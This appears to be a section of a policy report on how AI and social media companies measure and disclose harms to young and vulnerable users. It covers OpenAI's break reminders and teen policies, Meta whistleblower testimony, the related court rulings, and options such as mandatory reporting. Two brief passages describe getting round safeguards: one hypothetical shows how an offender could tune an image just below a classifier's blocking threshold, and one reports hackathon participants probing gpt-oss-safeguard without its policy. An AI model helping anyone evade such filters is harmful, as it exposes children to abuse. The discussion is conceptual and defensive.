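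OpenAI also made it more explicit in its Model Spec that the model should support and respect users' relationships with other people. The October tests are good evidence that the updated model followed the company's policies more often, but they do not show whether users went on to see more of their friends, which is the outcome the rule is meant to protect.

The evidence is thinnest for the break reminder, a message ChatGPT shows during long sessions. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025. In its October post on the taxonomy and the test results, OpenAI listed the reminders among the changes it had already made, but reported no test of whether they reduce reliance. Neither the 2025 trial with the MIT Media Lab nor the later trial in which people stopped using AI tested reminders.

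The reminder also depends on session length, not on the harmful attachment the taxonomy describes. A student revising for an exam could get a reminder, while someone who confides only in ChatGPT for ten minutes every night might never see one. Reminders may still be worthwhile, since they inconvenience users little and could help people who lose track of time. OpenAI already compares versions of its models on live traffic. It could also show reminders to a random half of consenting adult users and, several weeks later, ask both groups about dependence and time with friends.

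The findings on reliance have also been slow to reach other developers in a form they can run. None of OpenAI's six teen policies covers reliance directly, although the roleplay policy comes close. Everyone.ai has since written its own first policy on exclusive attachment and overreliance. Its chief scientist, Mathilde Cerioli, describes content policies as a first step towards studying how a model's behaviour affects young people over time.

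### What helps designers use the guidance

Designers may not follow a published guide. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who welcomed the teen policies, says that many developers start from scratch because they lack clear rules to build on. His comment suggests a need for such policies, but he made it on the day they were released, and Common Sense Media helped develop them.

Practitioners have at least tried the underlying tool, gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST's *Open collaboration in action inside the open safeguard hackathon* describes an event where participants built projects with it. One team tested complex policies on transcribed speech. Another removed the policy to see which controversial statements the model would label "good". These projects show that practitioners can adapt the tool and look for its flaws, but not whether finished products use it or whether it protects anyone.

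Concrete examples probably help most, because two designers can agree that an app should not promote "harmful body ideals" and still disagree about whether a weight-loss diary does. Examples of what a policy allows and what it prohibits give them specific cases to debate and test. OpenAI's user guide suggests four to six examples per policy and recommends running a new policy on sample content before launch, which can reveal a definition that is too broad.

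Designers also need to know a safeguard's drawbacks. OpenAI is fairly open about those of gpt-oss-safeguard, including its speed and the cases where another classifier would do better. Its October 2025 post has no comparable information about the break reminder, such as how often designers should show it or how many people ignore it.

Designers most need the original evidence when they want to change a rule. OpenAI says it based the teen policies on a careful review of research into how teenagers differ from adults, but its announcement does not name the studies. A developer making an app for 17-year-olds might reasonably want looser limits than one making an app for 13-year-olds. Without the studies, neither can easily tell which limits have strong evidence and which are cautious guesses.

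## What companies publish and what they withhold

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. A list of test questions loses much of its value once anyone can read it, and nobody should be able to look up what a suicidal teenager told a chatbot. But companies also withhold findings that could drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. A developer's good reasons for withholding its test questions may not justify withholding the results.

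### Reasons for secrecy

People can use details of a safeguard to get round it. Suppose a classifier scores each image from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.8. An offender who knew the threshold and could run the classifier could alter an image until it scored 0.79. An offender who knew only that the classifier misses 15 percent of abuse images would not know which ones. Similarly, a 14-year-old who knew the exact weight OpenAI's age prediction gives each signal could use that to evade it, but knowing the share of 14-year-olds it recognises would not help.

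Publishing some error rates carries a risk. If a company announced that its classifier missed most abuse videos, offenders could switch from images to video. The company could reasonably wait to publish the figure until the weakness was fixed, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

Models can also learn the answers to a published test, because developers train them on text from the internet. Suppose a model handles 80 percent of 1,000 test conversations well. If 300 of them leak into its training data and it learns to handle all 300, its score rises to 86 percent (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80), although its replies to real users are no better. A developer can avoid this by publishing only a few of the conversations and keeping the rest private. It can still publish the score, the number of conversations and how it chose them.

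Privacy is the best reason for withholding conversations. Removing names is not always enough, since a person may describe events that relatives or classmates would recognise. Totals are much safer, because nobody could identify a user from an estimate that 1.35 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning. But at the same rate, a school with 1,000 users would have only one or two pupils showing these signs, so a company should not publish figures for groups that small.

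Findings can also help a company's opponents in court. That risk falls mainly on the company, but some employees argue that publication misleads the public too. A high-ranking data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research because others would misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The worry is reasonable because readers can easily mistake a count of distressed users for proof that a product distressed them. But a company can reduce misreadings by publishing its methods along with the results. If the research leaks instead, the public may see the numbers without the explanation.

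Openness can hurt sales. A company that reports a failure rate of 5 percent may lose customers to a competitor that has a rate of 10 percent but doesn't report it. François and colleagues call this a "tragedy of first movers", in which no company wants to be the first to publish imperfect results, so none does. Requiring every company to report the same measures would largely solve the problem.

| Information | What could go wrong if a company published it | Whom secrecy mainly protects |
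|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Readers blame the product for all the distress among its users | The company |
| Definitions | A few people reword requests to avoid a category | The company |
| Test scores | The product looks worse than competitors with no published scores | The company |
| Error rates | Offenders learn of a broad weakness before the company fixes it | Mostly the company |
| Test items | Models learn the answers, and the test stops measuring safety | Users |
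| Detection thresholds | Offenders learn how far they can go | Users |
| Raw conversations | Strangers read what people wrote in private | Users |

OpenAI has published some information of each of the first four kinds, including error rates in its CSAM classifier card, so it is hard to argue that such disclosures are too dangerous in general. The case for keeping the last three kinds secret is much stronger, though a company can still let trusted outsiders inspect them in confidence.

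### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

The best-documented dispute over withheld safety research concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and sells virtual reality headsets. In September 2025, two of its former researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children. They said Meta tightened its control of research after 2021, when another former employee, Frances Haugen, gave Congress internal findings about teenagers' mental health.

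*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes a study in which 44 percent of VR users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. Rudeness was reported by 39 percent of users and physical sexual advances by 14 percent. Harm in VR caused anxiety or stress for 47 percent of women and 23 percent of men. According to Sattizahn, Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from the research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also testified that his team found children in Germany receiving demands for sex acts and nude photographs, and that Meta told him to erase the evidence.

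Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, told senators that Meta would not let her study how common harm to children was in its VR software. She was the first researcher whose job was to find out whether that software was safe for children, and she started in 2022, eight years after Meta bought the headset maker Oculus. Teenagers and parents regularly told her about harm in VR, and she learned that bullying, sexual assault and requests for nude photographs were not uncommon. Without the research, she could not tell the senators what percentage of children experienced them. A company lawyer reviewed her work and told her which research she could do.

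The restrictions also applied to surveys, according to a letter from senators published by Senator Blackburn's office. The letter quotes guidance against asking teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. Such a rule can be reasonable, since these subjects may upset participants or prompt disclosures that researchers are not prepared to handle, but a company can arrange for trained staff and support, as hospitals and universities do. If it bans the questions, it cannot learn from its surveys whether its product contributes to eating disorders.

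Meta's spokesperson said the whistleblowers' evidence had been "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". In written answers after the hearing, Sattizahn (2025) replied that six current and former researchers had given sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Together, these are much stronger evidence than one person's memory, though the whistleblowers chose which documents to hand over. The allegation about Germany is harder for outsiders to check, because if evidence was erased on orders, little would be left to find.

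### The study of people who left Facebook

Court filings describe an earlier Meta study, Project Mercury, which began in 2020. Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents cited in a lawsuit by US school districts (Carrier Management, 2025). The districts allege that Meta had found causal evidence of harm and shut the research down instead of publishing it.

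Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). LegalReader reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, described the study as a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects. People who believe that Facebook is bad for them may feel better after leaving it because they expect to. Stone said the pilot did not solve this problem, so Meta did not continue.

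Expectation effects are a weakness in this kind of study because participants know they have stopped using Facebook. Zhao and colleagues had the same problem when they paid people to give up AI assistants, but they published their results, so readers can judge how much it matters. Meta could also have published its results, and it could have tried to reduce the problem, for example by asking participants beforehand what they expected and recording sleep or time with friends as well as mood.

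Companies routinely end failed pilots, so Meta's decision does not by itself prove that it wanted to hide the result. The case against Meta would be stronger if its researchers had considered the finding sound and managers had overruled them. Outsiders would need the full data and the internal discussion to decide.

### What the courts have decided

The Superior Court of the District of Columbia has examined what Meta's lawyers told its researchers. Companies can normally keep legal advice private, but this privilege does not cover advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Judge Yvonne Williams applied this exception to four internal documents from 2022 and 2023 in her October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

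In two of the documents, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability. The lawyers worried that government investigators could use the findings. Another document described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of lawsuits. The last was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

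Judge Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on legal advice to engage in misconduct, but did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Even if that is true, lawyers could have kept findings out of reports or prevented researchers from collecting data.

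In January 2026, a federal judge in California reached a different result, holding that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). In July, the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn Judge Williams's order. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had filed a brief against the order, the court refused because it found no "clear and indisputable error", a conclusion a court can reach without agreeing with the original decision.

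At a trial in August 2026, lawyers for 29 states accused Meta of covering up research that showed Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). Eight days after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay states and territories up to $17.1 billion and to change its products for teenagers. Because Meta settled, the jury never decided whether there had been a cover-up. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal but raised concerns about how Meta was handling legal privilege (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

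More documents have since become public. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta rejected internal proposals to study social media's effect on teenagers' health and set a goal of getting academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who has linked social media to a decline in mental health. The documents support the claim that Meta discouraged some research, but the claim that it destroyed evidence still depends mainly on the whistleblowers.

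### OpenAI and regular reporting

The most similar dispute at a chatbot developer is about how often OpenAI should publish figures on its users' mental health. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, warned after leaving that AI developers were moving ahead without adequate safety measures. Fortune (2025) reported that he studied the long ChatGPT conversation of Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness and spent about three weeks believing that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger.

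In October 2025, Adler called in the *New York Times* for OpenAI to report its mental health figures regularly, perhaps every quarter. The company had just published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. Adler objected that it gave no earlier figures for comparison, so readers could not tell whether the problem was growing. Georgetown Law (2025) also criticized OpenAI for not explaining its methods in detail or committing to regular updates.

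OpenAI has not adopted such a schedule in its main reports since then. Its February 2026 update on mental health described new tests with long simulated conversations and discussed the lawsuits against it, but gave no new estimates of how many users were in distress. OpenAI promised to share more about the tests within weeks, and it has since published many scores in its system cards. Adler had asked how many people are having difficult conversations, but these scores measure how well a model responds to them.

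OpenAI has one good reason for caution. A change in its definitions or classifiers can change the estimate even if users have not changed. But after each change, it could apply the old and new versions to the same sample. A company that can run a classifier over a sample of conversations once can also do so every three months at modest cost.

This dispute is much less serious than the one at Meta, because Adler asked OpenAI to publish more and did not accuse it of altering or erasing studies of children. The plaintiffs who say OpenAI ignored internal warnings about GPT-4o make a more serious charge, but they have not yet proved it in court.

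### When measuring a harm creates evidence

When a company measures a harm, it creates a record that it knew about the harm. Lawyers can then ask why it did not act sooner or warn the public. A company that never measured the harm can say it didn't know, but this is only a partial defence because courts can also ask what a careful company would have found out. Even so, proving what a company should have known is usually harder than producing the company's own report.

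Some laws strengthen this incentive. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a US law on data from children under 13, places duties on general-audience services when they know a user is that young. Savage testified that Meta avoided gathering data on underage VR users, partly because it would have had to remove those users. A chatbot developer faces a similar choice when it decides how hard to look for children who gave a false age.

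Sattizahn's work shows how research can later be used against the company that paid for it. He told senators that 0.16 percent of people using Facebook Marketplace reported physical threats or assault in a month, or about 1.6 million people if the service had a billion shoppers. In their lawsuit, the states also relied heavily on Meta's own research and internal communications, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

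Corporate lawyers know that internal documents can hurt a company. In the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, business groups opposed the D.C. order and cited an article for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Advising staff to write carefully is legitimate because a careless phrase can misrepresent a finding, but the advice becomes harmful when staff can follow it only by leaving the finding out.

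There is fairly good evidence that legal risk has discouraged research at Meta. Both witnesses described this under oath or in formal testimony, and lawyers quoted in the D.C. documents cited lawsuits as a reason to change studies. Savage believes that reports she published internally in early 2022 would not have passed review a year later. How much legal risk discourages research at AI companies is unknown, because the public rarely learns about research that a company decides against.

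Lawsuits can also push companies to disclose more. OpenAI introduced parental controls and published its mental health estimates soon after families began to sue. Withholding findings carries its own legal risk, since the states accused Meta of misleading the public as well as harming children. Publishing its findings would have weakened the accusation of deceit but strengthened the accusation that Meta knew of the harm.

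Barring plaintiffs from using safety studies as evidence could encourage companies to do more research. US courts apply a similar rule to repairs. If a shop fixes a broken step after someone falls, the injured person generally cannot use the repair to prove negligence, so the owner has no reason to leave the step broken. Safety studies are different because they often show what a company knew before a person was hurt. Excluding them would make it much harder for families to prove that a company ignored its own research. Requiring every company to measure the same harms would reduce the advantage of not knowing about them, and plaintiffs could still use the studies as evidence.

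### Ways to get more disclosure

A fixed schedule makes it harder for a company to publish only good news. Even if the true share of distressed users never changed, sampling error would move the estimate slightly up or down each quarter. A company that published only when the estimate fell would appear to be improving steadily. Quarterly reports would prevent this, provided the company kept its definitions or recalculated the old figures. But a company can easily abandon a voluntary schedule, as OpenAI's forecasts of ChatGPT's failures show.

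Confidential access suits information that is too sensitive to publish. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for private data from very large online platforms and search engines. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. The regulator decides who qualifies, so companies cannot limit access to friendly researchers. Researchers who get access must make their results public. The rules cover only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, so a popular chatbot is not automatically covered.

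Under Meta's teen social media settlement, an independent auditor will be able to see raw data and internal documents and report concerns to the states. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute expects the audit reports to be confidential (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If they are, parents will have to trust the states to act on findings that parents cannot read. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That could produce public findings, but teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who do not.

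Companies can share some information with each other without publishing it. They already exchange digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and they could also exchange new slang for self-harm or examples of conversations their classifiers got wrong. A neutral organisation is better placed to hold full test sets, as François and colleagues propose for classifiers that detect child sexual abuse material. This sharing can improve products quickly, but it doesn't help families judge which product is safer.

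Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has decided to hide, and without them the public might never have heard of the VR research. But they often speak late. Savage left Meta in 2023 and testified two years later. Companies may also respond to a leak by limiting who can see research, as both witnesses say Meta did after 2021. Savage worried that her testimony would make conditions worse for her former colleagues. Legal protection for whistleblowers also cannot recover data that nobody collected, so it is more useful alongside a duty to do the research.

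Regulators can also require companies to disclose information. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Because all seven had to answer, none was at a disadvantage for disclosing before its competitors. However, the answers go to the commission, which can omit commercial secrets from anything it publishes.

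Lawmakers have begun to require public reports as well. After the Meta hearing, one member of the subcommittee called on Congress to pass new transparency laws (Office of Senator Coons, *Senator Coons calls for passage of transparency and accountability laws*, 2025). The Meta settlement also includes an order against misleading claims about safety features (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Such a ban does not require a company to publish anything, so it works best when there are figures to check the claims against.

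California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires operators to publish their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. As enacted, it also requires them to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services.

The number of users a chatbot refers to crisis services could mislead on its own. Suppose two companies' chatbots each have 10,000 users in crisis, and the first refers 9,000 of them to a crisis service while the second refers 5,000. The second company would report fewer referrals, and its chatbot might look safer, although it failed to refer 5,000 users, five times as many as the first. For a fair comparison, each company would also have to estimate how many users needed a referral and how many of them received one.
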